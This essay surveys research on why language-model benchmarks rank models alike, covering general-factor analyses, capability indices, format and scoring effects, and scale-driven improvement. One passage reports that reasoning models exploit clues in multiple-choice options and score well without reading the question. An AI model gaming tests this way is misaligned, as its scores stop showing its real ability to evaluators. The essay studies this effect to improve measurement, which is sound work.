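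How far this counts against convergence depends on whether the retrieved items test the same thing. One HellaSwag item opens with advice on how to learn about ancient Hinduism, but a model could complete it sensibly with very little knowledge of the religion. For the purposes with a dedicated benchmark, human judges gave the retrieved items an average relevance of 0.58 out of 1, while an automatic judge gave them 0.88. The researchers analysed only purposes with an average human rating of at least 0.5, which corresponds to "partially relevant". With eight models, chance alone also gives tau a standard deviation of 0.29. The reversals are therefore good evidence that a shared topic does not guarantee a shared ranking, but weaker evidence about how closely two carefully made tests of one ability would agree.

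## The case for one general ability behind the scores

The simplest explanation for the agreement is that models differ mainly in one ability and every benchmark draws on it. Psychologists have argued for such an ability in people since 1904, and researchers have applied the same argument and methods to language models. The best evidence, beyond the correlations, is that one number per model reproduces most benchmark scores fairly well, and that a few numbers taken from standard benchmarks have predicted how stronger models would do on quite different tasks.

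### Spearman's argument for a common cause

For *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, Spearman (1904) tested how finely 123 people, most of them schoolchildren, could distinguish musical pitches, shades of grey or weights. He compared the results with several estimates of intelligence, including rank in school examinations. Because older pupils have had more schooling, he also made a version of the school ranking that removed the influence of age. In that version, a boy who came 20th in the examinations and was the 22nd oldest ranked above one who came 15th and was the 16th oldest.

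People who did well on one measure tended to do well on the others. Many causes could produce that, so Spearman also relied on a more specific pattern in the sizes of the correlations. Suppose four tests load on one factor at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 and have nothing else in common. The correlation between any two tests is then the product of their loadings, so the first two correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and the last two at 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Multiplying these two correlations gives 0.30. The other two ways of dividing the four tests into pairs also give 0.30 (0.63 × 0.48 and 0.54 × 0.56), because each product contains every loading once.

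Real tests don't have to follow this rule, so when a set of tests does, that is better evidence for a single factor than positive correlations alone. Spearman's correlations came close to following it. He concluded that all intellectual activities share one common function, and that whatever else a test measures is specific to that test.

### The same pattern in 591 language models

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) applied this kind of analysis to language models. They took scores from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, in March 2024. Many of the 3,862 models listed were slight variants of one another, so they removed near-duplicates, which left 591. Nine of their twelve tests consisted of MMLU questions. The other three were GSM8K, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. In WinoGrande, a model completes a sentence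 with one of two nouns.

All the correlations were positive, with a mean of 0.73. Human ability tests typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50. Human tests are noisier, but that does not explain the whole difference. If their reliability were only 0.75, correcting for it would raise the human figure to between 0.60 and 0.67, still below the uncorrected figure for models. The models may also differ more from one another than people in a typical study do, which would raise the correlations, just as it would in a sample of people ranging from small children to professors.

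Ilić and Gignac had expected four narrower abilities beneath the general one: reasoning, knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. That structure did not fit the data, and neither did a general factor alone. By Spearman's rule, if a single factor explained the correlations among four tests, then splitting the tests into two pairs and multiplying the two pairs' correlations would give the same product for all three possible splits. For HellaSwag, European history, GSM8K and a composite of algebra, statistics and econometrics questions, the published correlations give products of 0.41, 0.46 and 0.63. The largest comes from pairing HellaSwag with history and GSM8K with the composite, so each of those pairs shares something beyond what all four tests have in common.

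The structure that did fit had a general factor for all twelve tests and a weaker factor for the knowledge and reading tests, plus allowances for three pairs of very similar tests. The general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variance, with loadings from 0.64 to 0.96. The reasoning tests formed no factor of their own. This is weak evidence against a separate reasoning ability, because two of the three tests were mathematical and Ilić and Gignac considered all three no better than acceptable measures of reasoning.

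Larger models tended to score higher on the general factor, which correlated with parameter count at 0.54 (Pearson) and 0.62 (Spearman). Scores rose most steeply up to about ten billion parameters. Parameter count explains a substantial part of the variation in the general factor, but less than half. Ilić and Gignac had no comparable data on other likely causes, such as the amount and quality of training text.

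They called the factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement. The case for achievement comes from earlier work by Gignac and Eva Szodorai, who define intelligence by performance on novel tasks. By that definition, someone who has memorized the answers to a reasoning test shows achievement rather than intelligence, however hard the questions are. Language models train on so much text that researchers can rarely be sure a task is new to them. The tests also had no spatial tasks, another reason to avoid the term "artificial general intelligence". Achievement could be general too, so the distinction matters less to whether one general ability lies behind the scores.

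### Why the reported share runs from half to 90 per cent

*Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023), an earlier paper by one of the two researchers, put the general factor's share at 85 per cent. The later study used different data and a different method, so its figure of 66 per cent is not simply a correction. The 2023 study kept near-duplicate models and dropped any subject on which more than a fifth of the models scored below 26 per cent, about the level of random guessing. Nearly all of its 22 remaining tests were MMLU subjects. It also fitted a single factor, which absorbed shared variation that the later study assigned to the second factor. A separate analysis of 88 models on GLUE, an older collection of language-understanding tests, also gave 85 per cent.

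Other researchers have since found a dominant dimension in different collections of scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyses ten widely used benchmarks, all of which load above 0.76 on one factor. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) use principal components instead.

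| Study | Models | Tests | Dimension | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić | 1,232 | 22 | single factor | 85% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | general factor beside a second factor | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | single factor | 75% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | first principal component | nearly 80% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | first principal component | 90% |

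These shares are not directly comparable because they were calculated with different methods. Ilić and Gignac's twelve tests have a mean correlation of 0.73, so their first principal component must explain at least 75 per cent of the variance, which is close to the figure from Ruan and colleagues. The share also depends on which benchmarks are used. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which analyses newer and more varied benchmarks, the first component explains only about half the variance. Many scores were missing from that data, and Epoch AI filled them in from the scores of similar models.

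Ilić repeatedly drew two sets of ten tests with none in common, extracted a general factor from each, and found that the two factors ranked models almost identically, with a mean correlation of 0.99. This is weaker evidence for a single ability than it appears, because high correlations between individual tests guarantee such close agreement. If every pair of tests correlates at r, the totals of two separate sets of k tests correlate at kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). This gives 0.98 for sets of ten tests and the average correlation of 0.84 in Ilić's main analysis. Separate skills that all rise with model size could therefore produce the same result. The finding does show that an overall score need not depend much on which tests one picks, at least when nearly all of them come from MMLU.

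### Predicting new tasks from a few components

Ruan and colleagues analysed the scores of 77 models on eight benchmarks. The models came from 21 families, where a family is a set of models made in much the same way at different sizes. The first three principal components accounted for about 97 per cent of the variance in the scores. The first was roughly an average of all the benchmarks, the second put more weight on mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflected programming.

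They then used a model's standing on the three components, S₁, S₂ and S₃, to predict its accuracy on a task outside the original eight benchmarks:

accuracy ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b₁S₁ + b₂S₂ + b₃S₃))).

Each task has its own values of a, b₁, b₂ and b₃, which are the same for every model. Ruan and colleagues estimated them from weaker models and checked the predictions on stronger ones. In the standard set-up, they fitted the curve to 47 models trained with no more computing power than Llama 2 7B and tested it on the other 30.

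Some of the tasks were considered unpredictable. Small models do hardly better than chance at unscrambling words or answering questions in Persian, for example, while larger ones do well. The components predicted this improvement more accurately than model size or training computation did. For the arithmetic tasks, Ruan and colleagues left GSM8K out of the original benchmarks because it would have made the prediction too easy. They also published their formulas, then tested them on 20 newly released models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and the predictions were accurate.

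The method also worked for agent tasks, in which a model takes many actions in a row to reach a goal, even though none of the original benchmarks involved acting over many steps. The components accurately predicted GPT-4's performance on two collections of such tasks, and Claude 2's on one of them, from the scores of weaker models.

This is good evidence that models' abilities vary along few dimensions, but it does not favour a single dimension. Three components gave the best predictions in most of the experiments, and programming had a large weight in predicting agent performance. The forecasts could also succeed without a common cause. If developers improved several separate skills at a steady pace relative to one another, scores on some would still predict scores on the rest.

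### One scale for models and benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts the idea of a single ability into practice. It gives each model one capability number and each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale, much as a chess rating system can rate both players and puzzles. The equation in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty))).

This is the item response formula from the previous section, applied to whole benchmarks and with a slope added. The slope determines how sharply scores rise around the point where a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39 per cent on WeirdML and 25 per cent on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59 and 72 per cent. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting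 Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It uses no information about the models' size, date or training computation.

Models tested on more than one benchmark make it possible to put those benchmarks on a common scale. In Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, GPT-5 mini has a capability of about 142 and scores 78 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems and 19 per cent on the harder FrontierMath. If both benchmarks had a slope of 0.1, an assumption that simplifies the arithmetic, these scores would put their difficulties at about 129 and 156. A second model that scored 90 per cent on the competition problems would then have a capability of about 151 and a predicted FrontierMath score of 37 per cent. The actual index estimates all capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using many models that were tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks.

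Because every slope in the equation is positive, the more capable of two models has the higher expected score on every benchmark, and any reversal counts as noise. Epoch AI therefore assumes a single ability from the start, and the errors in the fitted scores show how well that assumption fits the data.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) measured those errors in the original version of the index, using 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. The equation accounted for an average of 71 per cent of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81 per cent on those with more than 40. That is a close fit for one number per model, but it was measured on scores that were also used to estimate those numbers.

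Ho and colleagues also made a more informative check, comparing the index with an outside measure. This measure estimates the longest task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. The index accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of task length. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, accounted for 75 per cent on its own, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62 per cent. The index therefore captures something that matters beyond the benchmarks used to build it, although newer models score higher on both measures, which alone would make the two correlate.

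Some of the remaining errors are systematic. Claude models did better than the equation predicted on a software benchmark and worse on one that involved images, where Gemini models did better than predicted. Ho and colleagues write that a single number cannot fully describe a model. Epoch AI now also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. *Domain-specific ECI* gives the example of a model rated 160 in mathematics and 155 in general. On a mathematics benchmark with a difficulty of 155 and a slope of 0.21, the mathematics rating gives an expected score of 74 per cent, while the general rating gives 50.

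*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) gives each test-taker four abilities and predicts left-out scores much more accurately than a single-ability version does. But its test-takers include people, who find some visual puzzles easy and advanced science questions hard, whereas many models show the opposite pattern, and no single scale can represent both. The four-ability version also needed extra assumptions, such as that each new release in a model series probably improves on the last, before repeated runs produced the same four abilities. Its better predictions are therefore weak evidence of how many abilities are needed to describe language models alone.

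### How training could produce a general ability

A language model spends most of its early training predicting the next piece of text, and the same measure of error applies whether that text is a chemistry lesson, a court judgment, a computer program or a quarrel in a novel. The model needs some chemistry to continue the lesson, and keeping track of who knows what helps it continue the quarrel. A change that reduces the overall error, such as more parameters or more training text, could therefore improve performance on many kinds of task at once. Some of what the model learns, such as how to follow a long chain of references or notice which earlier details matter, may also be useful for all of these tasks.

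Epoch AI notes that models trained simply to predict text from the web overtook specialized systems on one language task after another, which offers some support for a single general ability. Ruan and colleagues provide more systematic evidence. Within a model family, where the training recipe stays much the same and mainly the amount of computation changes, the first component rises nearly linearly with the logarithm of training computation. More of the same training therefore seems to raise scores across the board.

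A lower average error in text prediction could come from a single improvement that helps with every kind of text or from thousands of separate improvements, each useful for one kind. Either would raise all the benchmarks together, so the shared rise doesn't establish that one ability is responsible. The mechanism also applies less directly to recent models because, after text prediction, developers train them further on chosen tasks such as programming.

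### From a summary to a cause

A general factor can be a useful summary of scores without causing them. A consumer price index, for example, rises when bread and rent become more expensive, but it doesn't cause those increases. An infection, by contrast, causes both a fever and a headache, and curing it relieves both. For intelligence tests, Krakauer similarly distinguishes the statistical regularity in the scores from a single capacity that would explain it.

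The evidence so far supports the summary. To conclude that a general ability causes the scores, one must also assume that a single property of the model affects performance on every benchmark, and that no other common influence could explain the pattern equally well. Correlations cannot establish this. Psychologists have disputed the assumption since the early twentieth century, when Godfrey Thomson used dice experiments, described in *A Gaggle of g's*, to argue that overlapping group factors could produce Spearman's pattern. For language models, shared benchmark formats and the general improvement of newer models could also explain the pattern.

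The causal claim makes its own predictions, mostly about what happens when someone changes a model. If training raised the general ability by one standard deviation and changed nothing else, a test with a loading of 0.96 should rise by 0.96 of its own standard deviation, and a test with a loading of 0.64 by 0.64. The gains should be proportional to the loadings, whatever subject the training covered. In what Epoch AI calls the "deep" reading of benchmark scores, as opposed to the "contingent" one, a developer can only raise the common ability, and doing so improves everything. If the abilities were separate, training aimed at one should leave the others largely unchanged. To test these predictions fairly, researchers would first have to give all the models the same preparation for the benchmarks.

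A new benchmark could also distinguish between the explanations if its format, scoring and subject were all unlike anything developers had worked on. If one ability lies behind the scores, the new benchmark should still rank models much as the old ones do, provided that it is reliable and neither too easy nor too hard. The correlation should drop if the agreement comes from shared format, or from developers improving many separate skills one by one. Epoch AI proposes a test of this kind but sees two obstacles. Outsiders do not know what was in the training data, so they cannot be sure which tasks are unfamiliar to a model. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also probably attract more attention than the rest, which would make surprising failures look more common than they are.

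## The case that the benchmarks agree because they are built alike

Most capability benchmarks consist of short English questions, each with one accepted answer that a program can check. Many are multiple choice, with four lettered options. A model that is good at this kind of test could do well on all of them, whatever their subject.

Benchmarks may agree simply because they share a format, a scoring rule or a source. They may also agree because they all depend on the same auxiliary skills. Every item requires a model to read the prompt, work out what it asks and reply in the expected form, so differences in these skills affect every score. The two claims need different evidence. Changing the format of a question should weaken agreement that comes from shared design, but it may not weaken agreement that comes from shared skills, since a model has to read the question whether or not answer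 options follow it.

### Scoring formats in the study of 56 benchmarks

Desai and colleagues checked whether benchmarks agree more when they share a label or a format. They used the benchmarks labelled reasoning, comprehension and refusal, because each label covers more than one format. Some of these benchmarks are multiple-choice, and others require a free response. Either a program compares the free response with a stored answer, or a second language model (an LLM judge) grades it.

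A clustering algorithm put most of the judge-graded benchmarks in a separate group, but it did not cleanly separate multiple-choice benchmarks from those with stored answers. It placed one refusal benchmark, the multiple-choice version of the safety test SG-Bench, among the other multiple-choice benchmarks and away from the other refusal benchmarks.

The researchers then ran a partial Mantel test, a regression that predicts the correlation between two benchmarks from whether they share a label and whether they share a format. Each benchmark appears in many pairs, so the pairs are not independent. The test accounts for this by shuffling the benchmarks many times and counting how often a shuffle produces a coefficient at least as large as the original.

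| How the regression codes format | Coefficient for shared format | Coefficient for shared label |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, stored answer or LLM judge | 0.275 (p < 0.0001) | 0.138 (p = 0.003) |
| LLM judge or anything else | 0.526 (p < 0.0001) | −0.058 (p = 0.998) |

Format and label nearly coincide in this analysis, because every judge-graded benchmark is a refusal benchmark and a judge grades 9 of the 10 refusal benchmarks. The other benchmarks are 8 for reasoning and 2 for comprehension. This overlap weakens the finding that format predicts agreement twice as well as the label does, and that in the second version the label predicts nothing. Of the 190 pairs, 65 share both label and format in the second version, and 90 share neither. Only the remaining 35, which share one but not the other, can be used to separate the two influences. Of those, 19 include the multiple-choice version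 of SG-Bench, and the other 16 match a reasoning benchmark with a comprehension benchmark. Those 16 pairs agree well, and the regression attributes this to their shared format, although a general ability would produce the same agreement.

The SG-Bench result may also have another explanation, which is that choosing between two options depends more on comprehension than declining a harmful request does. The benchmark's multiple-choice version correlates at 0.50 with LSAT, which is multiple-choice, but also at 0.51 with Synthetic Reasoning, which is not. When Desai and colleagues regraded four of the benchmarks with a different judge, the gap between the two coefficients stayed at 0.58, so the result does not come from one judge's peculiarities, but this check cannot separate format from label.

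The reasoning, knowledge and comprehension benchmarks in the study use multiple choice or stored answers, and none uses a judge. The clustering did not separate these two formats, which is evidence against format as the main reason that capability benchmarks agree.

Benchmarks of social bias provide a clearer case of a method effect, because several of them give separate scores for gender and race, which is close to the crossed design of a multitrait-multimethod matrix. The average correlation between gender and race scores from the same benchmark was 0.72 higher than that between two measures of gender bias from different benchmarks. If the scores mainly reflected the kind of bias, the second correlation should have been higher. A model's gender and race biases may well be related, but that would not explain why two measures of gender bias disagree. A benchmark's design can clearly affect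 its scores more than the trait it is meant to measure, at least where benchmark makers have no settled definition of that trait.

### Agreement within MMLU, and a measure built from single words

A shared source is harder to rule out than a shared format as the reason benchmarks agree. MMLU alone supplies dozens of subject tests with the same question style, instructions and scoring. *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild* (Wu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models on 88 benchmarks, most of them single subjects from MMLU or single tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. Spearman correlations between benchmarks were almost all high, at around 0.8, and were significantly higher within a suite than between suites.

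Wu and colleagues report that MMLU's history questions agree more closely with its chemistry questions than with another history benchmark. A method effect would produce this pattern, but they give no figure for the comparison and do not name the other benchmark. The history sets in their published lists all come from MMLU.

Their data cannot separate source from format either, because all the sets that they class as multiple-choice belong to MMLU and all the true-or-false sets belong to BIG-Bench Hard. The content also differs, as MMLU mostly tests knowledge, while the true-or-false tasks include evaluating logical expressions and working out whether a series of steps leads back to the start. Higher agreement within a suite could therefore come from its source, its format or the ability it tests.

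Ilić and Gignac's correlations allow a small test of whether tests agree because they come from the same source. Of the four tests that broke Spearman's rule, European history and the mathematical composite both come from MMLU. If a common source mattered most, those two should have shared something beyond the general factor. Instead, the composite shared something extra with GSM8K, which is free-response, and history shared something extra with HellaSwag. Among these four tests, subject matter seems to have mattered more than source.

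Wu and colleagues propose a way to compare benchmarks that they expect to be free of such effects. It uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a word from the words before it. A word's perplexity is 4 if the model gives it a probability of 0.25, and 100 if the probability is 0.01. Low perplexity suggests that the model was trained on similar text.

The researchers took 16.9 million words from web pages, books, code and other text, each with up to 30 preceding words, and recorded every word's perplexity under all 32 models. For each benchmark, they kept the 2 per cent of words whose perplexities tracked the models' scores most closely, in either direction. They then predicted the scores with a regression, adding one word at a time until no further word improved the fit enough to justify including it. This left about 30 words per benchmark. To compare two benchmarks, they averaged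 the rescaled perplexities of each benchmark's words for every model, then calculated the Spearman correlation between the two sets of averages.

Benchmarks with the same function, such as mathematics or coding, had an average correlation of 0.285, compared with 0.087 for benchmarks with different functions. Mathematics and logic correlated at 0.21, while coding overlapped least with the other functions. The extra agreement between benchmarks from the same suite or in the same format almost disappeared. Wu and colleagues conclude that the word lists approximate the true overlap between benchmarks, which ordinary scores obscure.

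That is doubtful because, with only 32 models, a search through millions of words will find some that fit by chance. If the perplexities were independent random numbers, the best of 16.9 million would still correlate at about 0.78 with any benchmark. The regression makes this worse because it fits 32 scores with 31 adjustable numbers, a weight for each of 30 words and a constant.

The researchers tested the regressions on held-out models. The average error was 0.075, compared with 0.180 for guessing the mean of the other models' scores. But as they describe the test, they refitted the regression each time without choosing the words again, so the held-out model had already influenced the choice of words. The mean is also an easy baseline. A regression on any word that strong models predict better than weak ones would beat the mean, even if the word had no specific connection to the benchmark.

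Rescaling causes a separate problem. Weak models have higher perplexity on almost every word, so Wu and colleagues put each model's perplexities on a common scale before comparing them. This removes much of the overall difference between strong and weak models, which is a large part of why benchmark scores agree. Low correlations after rescaling therefore don't show that the original agreement came from format.

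Noise would lower the correlations further. If each word list had a reliability of 0.11, a true correlation of 0.80 would appear as 0.087. Noise alone would not explain why benchmarks with the same function agree more, since on average it should shrink both figures in the same proportion. So the lists probably carry some information about function, but 0.285 and 0.087 are not trustworthy estimates of how much benchmarks overlap. Correlating two lists for the same benchmark, chosen from separate halves of the text, would give an estimate of the reliability.

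### Skills that every benchmark needs

An auxiliary skill, such as following instructions, can decide a score even on a simple task. Desai and colleagues asked one small model, Phi-3.5 Mini, whether online comments were toxic. When the prompt contained neither examples nor an instruction to reply only "True" or "False", the scoring program could score almost none of the answers. With the instruction, it could score nearly all of them. A model that ignored such instructions would rank near the bottom on many benchmarks, whatever they tested.

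In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) disabled parts of a model to try to measure which abilities each benchmark requires. They defined ten abilities, including deductive reasoning, quantitative reasoning and recall of details from a passage, and had OpenAI's o4-mini write 2,000 four-option questions for each. Ten experts reviewed a sample and picked the intended ability 92 per cent of the time.

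For each ability, the researchers estimated the importance of a parameter θ as

importance = | (∂L/∂θ) × θ |,

where L is the model's error on that ability's questions. The derivative says how fast the error changes as the parameter changes, so multiplying it by θ approximates the effect of setting the parameter to zero. They then set the most important 1.024 per cent to zero and ran the damaged model on ten benchmarks. They restricted this to the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Damaging the attention layers as well, which combine information across tokens, left the model writing repetitive nonsense.

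The impact of an ability on a benchmark is the share of the model's above-chance performance that the damage removes:

impact = (normal score − damaged score) / (normal score − chance score).

Every benchmark depended on several abilities, and the benchmarks' labels did not reliably indicate which ones. GSM8K depended most on long-term knowledge and understanding relations between entities, and only moderately on quantitative reasoning. LogiQA, a benchmark of logical reasoning, depended more on temporal and commonsense reasoning than on deduction. The two coding benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, showed the largest effects.

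These results fit the idea that benchmarks share many skills, but the method may not isolate the named skills. Kim and colleagues report exact scores for two abilities on GSM8K and on NQ-Open, where the model answers factual questions from memory. Random guessing scores zero on both benchmarks, so the impacts can be calculated directly from the reported scores.

| Ability disabled | GSM8K, normal 77.3% | Impact | NQ-Open, normal 17.9% | Impact |
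|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual recall | 73.5% | 0.05 | 12.0% | 0.33 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 74.2% | 0.04 | 13.6% | 0.24 |

Disabling the parameters labelled "quantitative reasoning" reduced the model's performance by 4 per cent on arithmetic word problems and 24 per cent on the factual questions in NQ-Open. If the label were accurate, arithmetic should have declined more. More likely, almost any damage to the model lowers its performance on NQ-Open. The parameters may also have a general function, such as handling four-option questions, since all ten question sets used to find them have that format.

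The profiles were not clearly consistent between models either. Similarity across the three models tested, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, averaged 0.64, where 1 means identical. Two profiles of random numbers between 0 and 1 would average above 0.7 under the same formula, although Kim and colleagues take values above 0.5 as a sign of broad agreement. The experiment is decent evidence that very different benchmarks depend on some of the same parameters, but only weak evidence about which abilities those parameters serve.

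### A general factor without a general ability

If benchmarks draw on overlapping skills, a general factor can appear even when those skills are unrelated. Godfrey Thomson made this point with dice and proposed what psychologists now call the sampling model. It assumes a large number N of independent skills that vary equally across test-takers. Each test draws on a random share of these skills, and a test-taker's score is the sum of their levels on them.

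Suppose one test draws a share p of the skills and another a share q. The first score has variance pN and the second qN, because the variances of independent skills add up. A given skill enters both tests with probability pq, so the tests have about pqN skills in common, and those shared skills produce all of their covariance. The correlation is therefore

r = pqN / √(pN × qN) = √(pq).

If one test drew on 81% of 1,000 skills and the other on 64%, they would use 810 and 640 skills and have about 518 in common. Their correlation would be 0.72, which is 518 divided by 720, the geometric mean of 810 and 640.

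Since √(pq) equals √p × √q, the tests correlate exactly as they would if each had a loading on one general factor equal to the square root of its share. Tests with shares of 0.81, 0.64, 0.49 and 0.36 would have loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Those are the loadings in the earlier illustration of Spearman's rule, so Thomson's model reproduces the pattern that Spearman took as evidence of a common cause. A factor analysis of the scores cannot distinguish Thomson's model from a common cause.

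Random sampling and a single factor both predict equal products, but Ilić and Gignac's tests did not produce them. Thomson's model can account for this if the overlap between tests is not random. Two mathematics tests, for example, would naturally draw on many of the same skills. But allowing non-random overlap lets the model fit almost any set of positive correlations, which makes it hard to refute.

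On this account, the correlation between two equally broad tests equals the share of skills that each one draws on. To reach Ilić and Gignac's mean correlation of 0.73, a typical test would have to use 73 per cent of all the skills on which the models differ. The correlations of around 0.8 that Wu and colleagues found would require about 80 per cent, even for tests as narrow as high-school chemistry or world religions.

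That is implausible if most of the skills are pieces of specialist knowledge, but more plausible if the models differ mainly in basic skills. The 32 models range from GPT-2, released in 2019, to the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. A model as weak as GPT-2 may fail both a chemistry question and a religion question because it can't reliably follow a question and select an option. Strong models all have these basic skills, so among them the overlap should matter less and correlations should fall. However, a drop in correlations would not prove the sampling model right, because restricting the range of models lowers correlations under any explanation.

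Accepting the model would also change what "general ability" means. If every benchmark requires reading and following instructions, an AI's score on the general factor partly reflects how well it does those two things. These are real and useful abilities, but most people have something else in mind when they hear that one AI "reasons better" than another.

### The same questions with and without options

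The most direct way to test whether format matters is to keep the same questions and change how models answer them. Multiple-choice options can give away the answer, and they do so on benchmarks meant to measure quite different abilities. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the correct option without seeing the question.

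| Benchmark | Accuracy from the options alone | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 39% | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro | 41% | 10% |
| TruthfulQA, second version | 83% | 50% |
| HellaSwag | 87% | 25% |

These figures come from a model trained to use the clues, and ordinary models may use them less. Without that training, the same small model scored 23 per cent on MMLU-Pro. But if some models are better than others at spotting a likely option, they will gain on both knowledge and commonsense tests, which would make the two kinds of test rank models alike.

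Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, found that models do differ in this way. They gave 27 models questions from 15 benchmarks, with and without options. When the models saw only the options, every reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem before answering, beat every other model. Reasoning models also tended to gain more from the options when the question was there. To separate this gain from lucky guesses, the researchers subtracted what guessing would add. For questions with k options, the excess is

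E = (accuracy with options − 1/k) − accuracy without options × (k − 1)/k.

Suppose a model answers 60 per cent of questions correctly without answer options. With four options, random guessing on the other 40 per cent would raise its expected score to 70 per cent. If it actually scores 90 per cent, the excess is 20 percentage points.

Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when given answer options. Some of that gap may come from strict grading of the free-response answers. For instance, a numerical answer counted as wrong if any extra digit the model gave was incorrect. Raman and colleagues concluded that multiple choice remained a good proxy for free-response performance if the models reasoned before they saw the options.

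The closest comparison for rankings comes from Chandak and colleagues, who asked 17 models questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond in both multiple-choice and free-response formats. The comparison covered 493 MMLU-Pro and 126 GPQA Diamond questions that human graders judged specific enough to answer without options. Another language model checked whether the free-response answers matched the reference, and was about as reliable as a human grader.

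The order of the models changed noticeably. A version of Llama 70B trained on outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, as did Gemma 3 27B. WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout dropped on GPQA Diamond, while some smaller commercial models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, moved up. Several changes were statistically significant, so format affects which of these models ranks higher.

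*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) put 150 news questions to six chatbots in both formats, yielding 850 usable pairs of answers. The chatbots ranked in the same order in the two formats, whichever grader marked the free responses. Two unrelated rankings of six models would have a 1 in 720 chance of matching exactly.

A change in scores need not change the ranking. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that, across five models, MMLU scores were 9.2 points higher with answer options than without. If every model gained 9.2 points, the order would stay the same. Whether the ranking changes depends on how much the gain varies between models, relative to the gaps between their scores.

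Suppose the gain has a standard deviation of 4 points and is unrelated to ability. In a group of models whose free-response scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, scores on the two formats would correlate at 15/√(15² + 4²), or 0.97. In a group of similar models, whose free-response scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, the correlation would be 0.71. The same format effect can therefore reorder similar models while barely changing the ranking of models that range from weak to strong.

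Benchmarks still agree strongly when their designs differ, which is the main reply to the claim that they agree because they are built alike. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, even though coding benchmarks usually run the model's program while mathematics benchmarks check a final answer. Ruan and colleagues used standard benchmarks to predict performance on agent tasks, which are very different from exam questions. Shared format may raise the correlations somewhat, especially within a suite such as MMLU, but it can't account for most of the agreement.

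The same reply does not rule out shared auxiliary skills as an explanation, because models need those skills in every format. A chatbot that misreads a question about the news is likely to get it wrong whether or not it is given answers to choose from.

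## The case that separate abilities rise together with size, date and training effort

Benchmarks could rank AI models alike even if the abilities they measure did not affect one another. Countries with good hospitals tend to have good roads because rich countries can afford both. Similarly, one language model may beat another at both coding and recalling facts because it is larger or newer, or because its developer put more work into it.

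A larger model can learn more from its training text, so it picks up more facts and more methods at once. A newer model benefits from what developers have learned about data and training since earlier models were built. A company that wants to sell one model to programmers, lawyers and students also has a reason to put training effort into the abilities each group needs.

### Deep and contingent worlds

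Epoch AI describes two hypothetical worlds, "deep" and "contingent", that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the deep world, developers can raise only one common ability. In the contingent world, models have many abilities, and improving each one takes completely different work. Developers do all of it because customers want models that can do many things. AlphaGo, which played the board game Go better than any human but could do nothing else, looked like a product of the contingent world.

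Whether we live in the contingent world matters for forecasts, because in that world developers have to invest in each gain separately. Epoch AI doubts that the number of tasks they can cover this way is limited in principle, so models could keep improving quite broadly, but only while the investment continues.

Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on its own benchmark data. The first component, which accounts for about half the variance, is close to a plain average of the benchmark scores. All its weights are positive, and the twelve largest lie between 0.19 and 0.30. Epoch AI then used parallel analysis, which compares the components with those of random data of the same shape, to check whether the other components were larger than chance would produce. The second was borderline, and the later ones looked like noise.

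The second component gives high positive weights to benchmarks in which a model operates a computer or does office tasks, such as OSWorld (0.35) and The Agent Company (0.42). Its negative weights are on two vision benchmarks and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models are all Claude models from Anthropic and the five lowest-scoring are all from OpenAI.

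Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and its models were excellent at it but not exceptional at advanced mathematics. In a purely deep world, the work on agents should have improved mathematics just as much. Epoch AI calls this a bit of evidence for the contingent world, which seems about right, because the component is barely distinguishable from chance. Epoch AI also filled in missing scores from similar models, which may have strengthened the component. If the models most similar to a Claude model are other Claude models, the filled-in scores will make the family look more uniform than it is.

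Even a well-established second component would not explain why most of the variation runs in one direction. It is uncorrelated with the first by construction, so it would show only that developers can push models in different directions. Epoch AI thinks that developers' heavy spending on specialized training material, such as practice environments for particular industries, may be stronger evidence for the contingent world. But practice in one industry could still help in others.

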